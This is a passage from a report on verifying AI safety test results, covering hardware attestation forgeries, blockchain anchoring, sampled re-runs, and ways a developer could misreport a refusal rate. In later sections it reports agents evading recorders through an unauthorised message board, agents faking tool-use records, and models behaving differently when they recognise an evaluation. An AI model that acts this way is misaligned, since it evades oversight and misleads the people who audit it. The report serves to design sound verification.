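WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestations. The TEE.fail researchers also used extracted keys against NVIDIA's GPU protection, which would let an attacker run AI workloads without a TEE, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) got a validly signed report without extracting a key. They started a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the server) containing software they chose, then replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one. This worked even in the stronger of Intel's two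 memory-protection modes. The Hacker News, in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), describes it as the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date system using Intel TDX, Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines, instead of only reading its data.

*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes a similar forgery on AMD processors that requires no tampering with the memory hardware. The team demonstrated it on one recent chip and considers two older generations potentially affected.

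With an attack like DDRop or Mior, our developer could run a program that only prints "985" and get an attestation with the measurement of the real test software. The signature would be valid, m would match the published program, and d would match the reported result.

Chip makers consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. AMD does treat Mior as a flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that corrected firmware is dated 12 August and that AMD plans to give server makers the version they need in December.

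The chip makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from Amazon and wants to protect its data from other customers and hackers. It is a poor fit for a safety claim, where the developer is the party under suspicion. A developer that tests its model on its own servers has the physical access and software control that these attacks require.

The two prototypes above ran on Amazon's Nitro system, which none of the five attacks targeted. But Nitro has no memory encryption and would not stop an Amazon insider with physical access, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A verifier who accepts Nitro's attestations is trusting Amazon, which is reasonable for a test of another company's model.

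### Dating an attestation against a flaw

Suppose our developer ran its test on an Intel server in March 2025 and anchored the attestation the same day. TEE.fail became public in October. Without the anchor, an auditor could not rule out that the developer read about the attack in October, forged an attestation and backdated it to March. With the anchor, the developer could have cheated only by having a working attack in March, seven months before anyone published one.

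That is a real benefit, but Hedera's argument depends on when someone first discovered a flaw, and usually only the publication date is known. Researchers tell manufacturers first and publish later, so at least a few people can exploit a flaw while the public still considers the chip sound:

| Attack | Manufacturer knew by | Made public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | February 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 7 months |
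| MilanLaunchy | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mior | 12 August 2026, the date of AMD's fix | November 2026 | 3 months |

SecurityWeek reported the disclosure of Battering RAM, another physical attack on Intel and AMD memory. MilanLaunchy is the first stage of the BadFuse attack. These gaps are minimums, since the researchers had to find each flaw before reporting it, and someone who wanted to exploit a flaw wouldn't report it.

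An anchor protects a hardware attestation less well than it protects a zero-knowledge proof against future quantum computers. It would be hard to build a large quantum computer in secret, but a few academics attacked Intel's chips with second-hand laboratory equipment, so the auditor can't rule out that someone else had done the same in March.

For some flaws, it isn't clear what counts as the discovery. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, began with a weakness in AMD's Milan processors that AMD had listed in a 2021 security bulletin. The bulletin gave no technical details, and nobody had publicly shown that the weakness was exploitable. An auditor who uses 2021 as the cut-off would reject nearly every attestation from these chips, but with a cut-off of May 2026 they would accept attestations from years in which a skilled attacker might have worked out what Shen and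 Qin did.

Shen and Qin's attack also undermines the other half of Hedera's argument, that verifiers can trust attestations made after a patch. AMD derives a signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a root secret in the chip, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Someone who steals one version's key can hash it further to get the keys for older versions, but not newer ones. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, from which they could derive every key. An attestation from a Milan chip that lists fully patched firmware may therefore be forged by someone who holds that secret. No patch exists for the physical attacks on Intel and AMD memory, so since October 2025 a recent date has been no reason to trust an attestation from a server that the developer can open.

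An auditor should compare the anchor's date with the earliest date anyone is known to have had the attack, and then ask who could access the machine.

### Where the machine stood

An attestation identifies the processor model, the firmware and the measured code, but not the machine's location. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for Ethereum, describes two ways to add location information.

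Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement relies on an identifier that each server includes in its attestations. The data-centre operator signs a statement that it owns the server with this identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifiers match. If the operator sells the server, the operator resets the identifier, which makes the old statement useless. Flashbots' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds a second attestation from a security chip or its virtual equivalent, whose certificates lead back to the operator. Unlike Intel's method, it can also cover the software that manages the server, but it is harder to deploy.

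Both methods depend on the operator's honesty and record-keeping. A stolen server keeps its identifier until someone resets it or the operator withdraws its endorsement, and a dishonest operator could hand an endorsed machine to an accomplice. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Intel had published its specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD chips. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular company has a particular server. Every TEE-based blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already used an admission list to restrict who could run a machine or began to do so.

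Location also matters to customers who want to check that they are talking to the audited model. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a weakness in connections that include an attestation: an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

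Proof of location helps our developer's claim only if someone else owns the location. If Google tests its own model in its own data centre, the endorsement is signed by the party whose claim is in question. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its attestation should run the test with an independent host. It could also repeat the test on TEEs from several makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, so that each verifier can rely on the one they trust. But every additional TEE would hold a copy of the weights, and a flaw in any one could leak the model.

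## Can an auditor check an anchored computation by running part of it again?

An auditor can check an anchored test by re-running a random part of it, if the developer anchored every record before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and shows whether the recorded answers came from the model. However, the auditor needs access to the model's weights, and the same model can give different answers to the same request on different hardware.

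### Commit, then sample

For our developer, the procedure would have four steps:

1. The developer runs the test and anchors the Merkle root of all 1,000 records.
2. The auditor picks 60 record numbers at random.
3. The developer hands over those 60 records with their inclusion proofs.
4. The auditor runs the same model on the 60 requests and compares the answers.

An auditor who only reads the sample can find mislabelled answers but not fabricated ones. Re-running the sample would also reveal that a developer had replaced 40 harmful answers with refusals, because the model won't produce those refusals again.

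The developer has to anchor all 1,000 answers before the auditor picks which 60 requests to rerun. If the developer knew the 60 requests before anchoring, it could run the model on only those, invent the other 940 answers and pass every check.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recorded answers are false. Each check then has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine record, and the chance that all 60 do is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the general formula. If a share p of the records is false, n checks find at least one of them with probability

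1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula allows the same record to come up twice. An auditor who never repeats a record does slightly better, and misses all 50 only 4.2% of the time. These are the chances of missing every false record without repeats:

| False records among 1,000 | 60 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 8.0% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |
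| 50 | 4.2% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

The difference between 985 and 945 refusals is 40 answers, so the auditor would need 71 checks rather than 60 to bring the risk of missing all 40 below 5%. Sampling works well for checking a claim about a rate like this one, but it is a poor way to find a single falsified record, such as one answer that gave working instructions for a weapon.

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the share of false records and barely on the total number of records. By Cankaya's figures, if 3,000 checks find no false records, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether the prover holds a million records or several billion.

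### Drawing the sample in public

As with a zero-knowledge proof, later readers can't rule out that a friendly auditor told the developer the sample in advance. To remove that doubt, the developer and the auditor can draw the sample from a later block, named in advance, just as they could select the requests. They publish a rule such as

seed = H(block value || Merkle root)
kth record number = 1 + (H(seed || k) mod 1,000),

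and continue until they have 60 different numbers. Anyone can repeat the draw and get the same 60. The developer must also be unable to anchor a second set of records after an unlucky draw, which a contract that accepts only one entry per test can ensure.

The block value can be manipulated. On Ethereum, whoever assembles a block can change a few bytes of free text in its header, and every change gives a new hash. An accomplice who assembles the block could compute thousands of variants within the 12-second slot and publish the one that suits the developer. With 100 variants, the chance that at least one selects a sample that misses all 50 false records is about 99%. The same attack would work against a draw of 1,000 requests from a larger pool.

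RANDAO, a random value that Ethereum uses to assign future block proposers, is much harder to bias. Each proposer mixes in a signature determined by its key and the current period, so it can only choose whether to publish its block or skip its turn and lose the income. One dishonest proposer at the right moment gets two draws instead of one, which raises the chance of a miss from 4.2% to 8.2%. A group that controlled the last three turns before the draw would have up to eight draws and a 29% chance of a miss. The auditor can compensate with more checks. With 200 checks, a single draw misses all 50 false records about once in 100,000 times, so eight draws would hardly help the group.

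On Bitcoin, the block hash is a reasonable choice because finding another valid block takes a great deal of computing. A miner who discarded a finished block to try for a different hash would give up 3.125 bitcoins and the block's fees.

The auditor can also commit to a secret number before the developer anchors its records, reveal it afterwards and mix it into the seed. A block producer working for the developer then can't tell which blocks would help, and the auditor can't change the number after seeing the block.

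### Why an honest re-run can differ

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when the computer works from left to right. If it adds the last two numbers first, it rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000, and the total is 0. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results varies with the chip and the software.

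Most of the resulting differences are tiny. But a language model picks each token by comparing scores, and when two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference can change the choice. Our developer's model might begin with "I'm sorry" on one GPU and "Sure" on another. So a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, and Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction.

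One remedy is to fix the order of operations on all hardware. RepOps, a software library described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), does this for the operations that Llama models need, so that different GPUs give bit-for-bit identical results. In the paper's tests, large matrix multiplications took up to 30% longer, and running or training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 60% longer. A developer could accept that delay for a safety test but would hesitate to slow down its whole service. If it used RepOps only for the test, the test would not use quite the same arithmetic as the product.

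Cankaya proposes to let the developer keep its usual software and record what determined the order:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the developer serves
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of all software
- how many requests the chips were processing together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. An auditor with this information can reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware, by simulating the order of the additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a simulator not yet optimized for speed. If the developer chooses tokens at random, it must also record the random numbers.

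The third remedy is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao et al., 2025) compares the intermediate results of each operation and accepts them if they lie within a tolerance, which it sets in one of two ways. The first tolerance is the largest error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic permit, so it never rejects an honest result but can accept some dishonest ones. The second is based on measured differences between several types of GPU, and for language models it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

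They then attacked their own system by nudging intermediate results towards a wrong answer while staying within the limits. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, succeeded under the permissive limits, but none succeeded under the measured limits, and the system raised no false alarms. Recording the data needed for the checks slowed the model by only 0.3%. These results are for 32-bit arithmetic. Companies usually serve large models in shorter number formats with bigger rounding errors, so an auditor would have to measure the limits again for the format in use.

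Even with a tolerance, the developer could record whichever output it preferred when "I'm sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied, and the auditor would have to accept either. This would matter only if many of the 1,000 requests produced such ties, which the auditor can check by counting them in the sample.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the auditor's re-run doesn't match the record, someone has to decide who is right. A third party could rerun the whole computation, but few have the hardware. Verde lets a referee settle the dispute by repeating one operation. This works because if two parties start from the same state and end with different results, they must have diverged at some first step.

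Arun and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for training. Suppose two companies train the same model from the same weights and data, and get different results:

1. Each company sends the referee hashes of the model's state at about 20 points during training. The referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ.
2. The companies repeat only the stretch before that point, with hashes at closer intervals, until they reach a single training step.
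3. Each company sends a list of hashes for that step, one for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs agree and the outputs don't.
4. The referee carries out that operation and rejects the company whose output is wrong.

The list in step 3 must hash to the value the company sent earlier for that step, so the company can't change its account partway through. With 20 points per round, each company repeats less than 6% of the training, but the saved states take up a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it would take to run the model.

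The same method works for our developer's test. If the developer and the auditor disagree about the answer in transcript 417, they compare hashes token by token, then operation by operation within the first token that differs. The referee then checks one matrix multiplication instead of the whole answer.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If all of them are dishonest and give different answers, the referee rejects all but one and accepts a wrong result. If they agree on a wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. The guarantee also requires honest parties to get identical results, which is why Verde comes with RepOps. TAO narrows disputes similarly but ignores differences within the tolerance. When the permissive limits can't decide the last operation, a committee votes on it using the measured limits, so a verifier has to trust that most committee members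 are honest.

Arun and colleagues expected the total computation to stay below ten times the original, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. The newest proof systems have cut the multiple for a proof to below 100, but for a large model, re-running still takes less computation.

### Deposits and challenge periods

In an optimistic scheme, nobody has to re-run the computation unless they suspect the result is false. The prover publishes a commitment to its result and locks up a deposit, and anyone may challenge the result within a set period. An unchallenged result stands, and the prover gets its deposit back. If someone challenges it, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, and the prover loses its deposit if it is found to have cheated. A party that misses a deadline during the dispute loses that round, so the prover can't escape a challenge by not responding.

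In *AZR*, Virani (2026) traces the use of this idea for AI to opML, a system that publishes only a hash on Ethereum if no one challenges the result. On Optimism, a secondary network of Ethereum, challengers have seven days to dispute a result. Virani considers the scheme fragile when someone can bribe or discourage the challengers, or when software acts on the result before the challenge period ends.

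This check works only if at least one honest party re-runs the computation, notices the error and gets its challenge through in time. A blockchain makes it harder to block the challenge. Allen and colleagues count resistance to censorship among the most distinctive features of blockchains, and a prover that could block a challenge for seven days would win by default. A blockchain can also hold the deposits and enforce the deadlines. However, Yao and colleagues, who tested their system on an Ethereum test network, say that a trusted central coordinator could do the same job.

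Posting a result on the chain doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. If provers are nearly always honest, a challenger pays for the re-runs and almost never wins a deposit, so potential challengers stop checking and provers can cheat safely. A regulator who later finds an unchallenged result on the chain can't tell whether anyone checked it. The problem is worse for a closed model, because outsiders can't re-run the test without the weights. Yao and colleagues therefore designed TAO for models whose weights are public, though a closed developer could give selected parties the access they need.

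Staked re-execution pays several validators to re-run the task instead of relying on volunteers. Each validator locks up a deposit, and any whose answer differs from the majority's loses money. A registry such as ERC-8004's could record their verdicts. Re-running the task multiplies the computation by the number of validators, and a lazy validator might copy someone else's answer. To prevent copying, each validator can first publish a hash of its answer combined with a random string, then reveal both the answer and the string once all the hashes are in.

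Penalties and random sampling work well together. Cankaya cites a model by Aumann and Lindell in which cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If an auditor checks 60 of 1,000 records at random, a single false record has a 6% chance of being detected, so the penalty must be about 17 times the gain. With 50 false records, the chance of detecting at least one is about 96%, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough.

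This arithmetic works for a company that sells answers for a few cents each and might save money by running a cheaper model. It works less well for our developer, because a good safety result could let it launch a product months earlier, which might be worth far more than any deposit it would agree to lock up.

Virani proposes software that would score each request by the money at risk, the exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data, then send it for a hardware attestation, an optimistic check or a zero-knowledge proof depending on the score. For a small language model and an assumed mix of requests, Virani estimates that this would cut blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving every request. Several of the measurements behind the estimate are projections from other work, so it shows how the costs might compare but not what a working system would save.

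### Plans for checking agreements between states

Cankaya's plan applies commit-then-sample to a much harder case, in which rival states such as the United States and China want to check each other's data centres without exposing their secrets. The plan separates recording evidence from evaluating it.

Simple devices on the network cables hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They don't interpret the traffic, and they run no software that an attacker could reprogram. They send the hashes to the prover and the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic itself. The prover also computes the hashes from its own copy to make sure the devices aren't leaking anything else.

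Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated facility inside the prover's data centre. The facility has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reconstructs the request, re-runs the model and checks whether the use was allowed. The facility releases only a minimal verdict, and only if all the sets agree.

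The fast chips that re-run the model may be compromised, so a small, simpler computer gives them the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claims. This prevents a compromised chip from simply copying that output.

Missing data counts as a failed check. A mismatch leads to an investigation, since the cause may be a fault or a wrongly recorded setting.

The recording is the most useful part of this plan for our developer. As in the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for training, a device outside the developer's control hashes the traffic, so the developer can't quietly drop runs it dislikes, provided it has no other way to move data in or out. Closing off other routes requires guards, inspections and defences against hidden radio or power-line signals. Cankaya calls the plan a working draft, and some of its parts don't exist yet, including a hard-wired filter that would strip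 hidden messages from network traffic.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar division in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. The prover's data centre produces commitments to its computations, and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected later checks the underlying data. A verifier can check a large body of records by asking the prover to reveal a small fraction of them. Harack and colleagues think a system for regulating data-centre AI could be ready within a few years of serious effort.

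The commitments could come from network devices, as in Cankaya's plan, or from the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips. Using the chips would be quicker, but the forged attestations of the past two years are a reason not to rely on them between hostile states. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that NVIDIA didn't design the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

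Neither design calls for a public ledger. In both, the prover and the verifier receive the commitments, and each can keep its own copy. The "model tenancy ledger" in an appendix to the Oxford report is a list of loaded models that a chip would store in its own memory. If two governments hold the same hashes and one later presents different ones, the other can detect the change without a blockchain. A member of the public would have no copy and would have to trust one of the governments to report the hashes accurately.

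## What must still be taken on trust from the prover?

A verifier who has checked an anchor, even one who has also checked a proof, an attestation or a re-run, must still trust that the prover recorded everything, reported more than its best result, released the same model it tested, kept the evidence available, controlled its keys and anchored on time, and chose a test that measures something useful. Our developer could fail on any of these without breaking a hash or forging a signature. Errors in a proof's circuit and forged hardware attestations are further risks.

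### Answers that never reach the log

Suppose the model refuses 945 of the 1,000 requests and complies with the other 55. The test software sends those 55 again, and the model refuses 40 of them this time because its answers are partly random. The software logs only the last answer to each request, so the log shows 985 refusals.

Every answer in that log came from the model. An auditor who re-ran a sample using the recorded random numbers would get the same answers, and a zero-knowledge proof of the transcripts would be valid. Only the 55 first attempts are missing, and the Flight Recorder wouldn't reveal them because it protects only the events that reach it.

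Agents can avoid a recorder too. Brömme cites an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into the Hugging Face break-in. They reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A recorder that covered only the approved channels would have missed this traffic, and its log would still have passed every check.

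The developer can rule out retries by fixing the model's random numbers in advance, for example by deriving them from a later block's hash and the number of each request. Each request then has one correct answer, apart from near-ties between tokens, and a re-run or proof would expose a second attempt.

An agent's recorder has to sit on the agent's only route to the outside world. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that a verifier can confirm that an unmodified copy handled the agent's actions. They haven't built this, and the verifier would still have to trust that the TEE is secure and that the agent has no other route.

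Brömme suggests comparing the log with an independent list of expected events. If our developer rents its computers, the provider's records might show 1,055 answers where the log has 1,000. If the developer owns the computers, it also controls their records, so they are not an independent check.

### The best of twenty runs

Suppose the developer records everything and its model truly refuses 98.5% of the requests in a very large pool. The developer runs the test 20 times, each time on a fresh sample of 1,000 requests, and anchors all 20 transcripts but reveals only the best one.

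The results differ by chance. With a true refusal rate p and n requests, the standard error, which measures the typical size of these differences, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.985 × 0.015/1,000) ≈ 0.0038,

or 0.38 percentage points. That is about 3.8 refusals in 1,000. The best of 20 results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer would report about 985 + 1.87 × 3.8 ≈ 992 refusals. The number of harmful answers would appear to fall from 15 to 8. With five runs the best result would be about 989, and with a hundred about 994.

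Each of the other 19 anchors is only a hash, so if the developer sends them from different addresses, outsiders can't tell that they belong together or that they concern safety tests.

Repeating the test can't by itself make a poor model look good. If the model's true refusal rate were 94.5%, the best of 20 runs would show about 958 refusals. The developer would gain more by testing different versions of the model. If it trained 20 versions whose true refusal rates averaged 94.5%, with a standard deviation of two points, the best measured result would be about 985. Most of this improvement would be real, because the winning version would refuse about 980 requests in a new sample. The published figure would therefore be slightly too high for that version, but badly misleading if the developer sold an average one instead.

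*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of testing on Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues also found 16 private variants on the leaderboard for vision models. They couldn't see the private scores, so they measured the effect by entering their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

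Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as users keep voting. Arena is right to question the paper's simulations, because their results depend on an assumed spread of scores. The paper also reports those results inconsistently, as a gain of 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. But the margin of error doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that publishes only its better score benefits from that chance variation.

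Arena's point about new votes is stronger. The bias affects only the data used to choose the winner, so our developer could choose its best run, test the same model on 1,000 new requests and report the second result. On average, that result would be 985 again.

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every submitted score permanently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets providers test several private variants, but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release.

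For anchored tests, the remedy is for the developer to register a plan before the first run. The plan should specify the model, the pool of requests, the grader, the number of runs and how the developer will combine their results. If the developer registers 20 numbered runs and reveals one, readers know that 19 are missing. An honest developer who reveals all 20 also gets a more precise result, because their average has a standard error of less than 0.09 points.

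A registered plan can also catch honest mistakes. The forum post *the prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* describes an experiment on how models behave when told they are being evaluated. The author had found a 22-point effect in one model and attributed it to the model's remarks about being tested. The effect disappeared in a pre-registered repeat on a separate sample.

Registration can't show how often the developer rehearsed beforehand. If a later block selects the requests, the developer can't rehearse the exact test, but it can still find out which model version usually does best. It could also register 20 plans under different names, so readers need to know in advance which address is official.

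### The tested model and the product

Meta's leaderboard entry also illustrates the problem of identity, because the model ranked was not the version Meta had released for download. The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder (2025), the entry's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the released version.

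Arena now requires a provider that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Users depend on that confirmation unless Arena discovers a difference, in which case it removes the model until it can retest it.

Our developer could make the same substitution by testing a cautious version and selling a more compliant one. Three steps would make this harder:

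1. *Identify each version.* The developer publishes a hash of every version it deploys, as part of the model's name. It runs the model in a repeatable way, so that someone with the weights can later reproduce an answer.
2. *Record the official test.* The safety test runs inside a TEE, which keeps the complete transcript, hashes the inputs and attests to the result.
3. *Put the model in escrow.* The developer deposits a copy of the deployed model, with the same hash, and commits to a schedule for releasing it. The release might come once publicly available models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcript.

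Software makers already use hashes similarly to show that two copies of an operating system contain the same components. But customers of a closed model have no copy to hash, so they would have to save their requests and the answers until the model is released, then run the released model on the same requests and compare the answers. Zero-knowledge proofs could show before the release that the committed model produced particular answers.

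The hash also has to cover the full configuration as well as the weights. Many services give the model hidden instructions before the customer's request and filter its answers afterwards. If our developer adds "refuse anything doubtful" to those instructions for the test and removes it for customers, the weights and their hash stay the same, but the refusal rate may change. When the hash covers the full configuration, any small correction produces a new hash, and someone must decide whether the old result still applies.

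The recorded test has the same weaknesses as hardware attestation, and it can't show how many tests the developer ran elsewhere. Escrow requires someone to store valuable and possibly dangerous weights without leaking them. The holder should also check the hash when the model arrives, since a developer could deposit a useless file that nobody discovers for years. Someone independent needs to judge whether the release condition has been met, because otherwise the developer can always say that public models haven't caught up.

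### Missing evidence

Suppose the developer anchors an accurate log of 945 refusals and 55 harmful answers. A year later, it says that a disk failure destroyed 40 transcripts, all of them harmful answers. Refusals now make up 945 of the remaining 960, or 98.4%, which is almost the developer's advertised rate, even though it changed no records.

An auditor can prevent this by counting missing transcripts as harmful answers, which brings the result back to 945 out of 1,000. This works only if the anchored log includes a count of its records. The rule would also penalise a developer who lost transcripts by accident, but storing a second copy of 1,000 transcripts costs very little.

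Since the anchor can't restore a lost payload, Bindschaedler and colleagues say the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the evidence and who may see it. Our developer could give an encrypted copy to an independent custodian on the day of the test. The custodian should open a few records straight away to check that the file and keys work.

A developer can also withhold a key and say it was lost. In the Flight Recorder, the developer can derive each transcript's key from a batch key, so if it opens 99 transcripts in a batch and says it lost the key to the hundredth, the auditor should ask what happened to the batch key. For the same reason, a company that has to delete personal data can't do so by destroying one transcript's key while the batch key survives.

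Publishing all 1,000 verdicts at the start, without the requests or answers, would keep the count from changing even if transcripts later disappeared. But nobody could check whether the grader had judged the missing transcripts correctly.

Deposits are less useful here than in disputes over computation. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest operators lock up money on the chain that others could claim by proving fraud. But if an auditor says a transcript never arrived and the developer says it was sent, a contract cannot determine who is right. The two sides need a custodian or another witness.

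### Stolen keys, late anchors and compromised machines

An angry employee with access to the developer's private key could anchor an invented transcript in the developer's name. The developer could also disown a genuine transcript with 945 refusals by saying that someone had stolen its key.

Secure hardware makes the key harder to steal. A threshold signature, which requires, for instance, any three of five people to sign, protects against one stolen share, but Brömme warns that all the shares may be kept in the same compromised environment. Our developer could give outside organisations enough shares that its own staff couldn't sign alone. It should also commit to using the chain to announce any theft, and accept responsibility for everything anchored before the announcement.

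A developer with full control of its key can still anchor late. If the test ends at 17:00 and the anchor appears at 09:00 the next day, the developer has had 16 hours to edit the transcript. A published schedule makes the delay visible, especially if the developer anchors at every scheduled time, even with nothing new to record. Someone independent has to watch for missing anchors, because the blockchain doesn't flag them.

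Network trouble can be a genuine reason for delay. Many secondary networks depend on one computer, called a sequencer, to order transactions. If the sequencer fails or excludes a transaction, users can usually submit it through Ethereum instead, so a sequencer failure might explain a delay of some hours, but not a week.

Regular anchors can also give false reassurance after a break-in. Suppose the developer anchors every 100 records, and an intruder takes over the recording computer just after request 650. The intruder can't change the first 600 records undetected, but can rewrite the next 50 and invent all later ones. The anchors would still arrive on time, and each would link correctly to the one before. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in 1999 that a tamper-evident log protects entries written before a break-in but can't guarantee that later ones are true, and Bindschaedler and colleagues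 accept this limit.

The auditor therefore needs other evidence of when the break-in happened. The auditor also needs a copy of the log on another machine, since an intruder who can't alter old records unnoticed may still delete them. The intruder could even be the system under test. Brömme notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found a few successful demonstrations of agents faking records of their tool use. Keeping the recorder on a separate machine reduces this risk, provided the agents can't reach that machine or falsify events before the recorder receives them.

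### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete record of the right model describes only how it behaved during the test. Suppose the model recognises 800 of the 1,000 requests as test questions and refuses 796 of them (99.5%), then refuses 189 of the other 200 (94.5%). The recorded refusal rate would be 98.5% (985 of 1,000), but the model would refuse 94.5% of customers' harmful requests that don't look like test questions.

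These rates are invented, but models do recognise tests, and their transcripts don't always show it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked after an interaction, while Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. An auditor who searched the transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

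Recognising a test doesn't always make a model safer. In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test (24% of those episodes, compared with 39% of the others), but this could partly be because obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests.

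A model's behavior seems to depend on the type of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than of safety. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may also comply more readily when a harmful request appears to have no real consequences. So the figure of 985 could be too low as well as too high.

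Refusal and test recognition may also depend on some of the same parts of a model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed the parts of QwQ-32B most associated with remarks about being tested. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even when it had made no such remark. The remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of it came from those parts' direct contribution to refusal, so the lower refusal rate doesn't measure how the model treats real customers.

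*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Anchoring the transcript to a blockchain would not have made the evaluation more conclusive.

The main remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for its alignment tests. Our developer could take the form and context of its test requests from real conversations, with customers' permission. Even so, the model could detect a test without mentioning it.

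### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

Some tests avoid part of the problem because nobody knows the right answers when the model responds. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a blockchain benchmark in which AI agents forecast real events. The questions come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on such events. Each round has four steps:

1. Before a deadline, the agent anchors a hash of its forecasts combined with a random string.
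2. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts and the string, and a contract checks them against the hash.
3. The contract reads the outcomes from the same independent system that Polymarket uses to settle its bets.
4. The contract scores each forecast as (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Lower scores are better. If an agent gives an event an 80% chance and the event happens, the agent scores 0.04. A market price of 60% would score 0.16, so the agent beats the market by 0.12.

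The developer must commit to the agent's forecasts before the outcomes are known, so it can't run the agent 20 times and submit the forecasts that turned out best. Recognising the test doesn't help the agent either, because it still won't know who will win an election.

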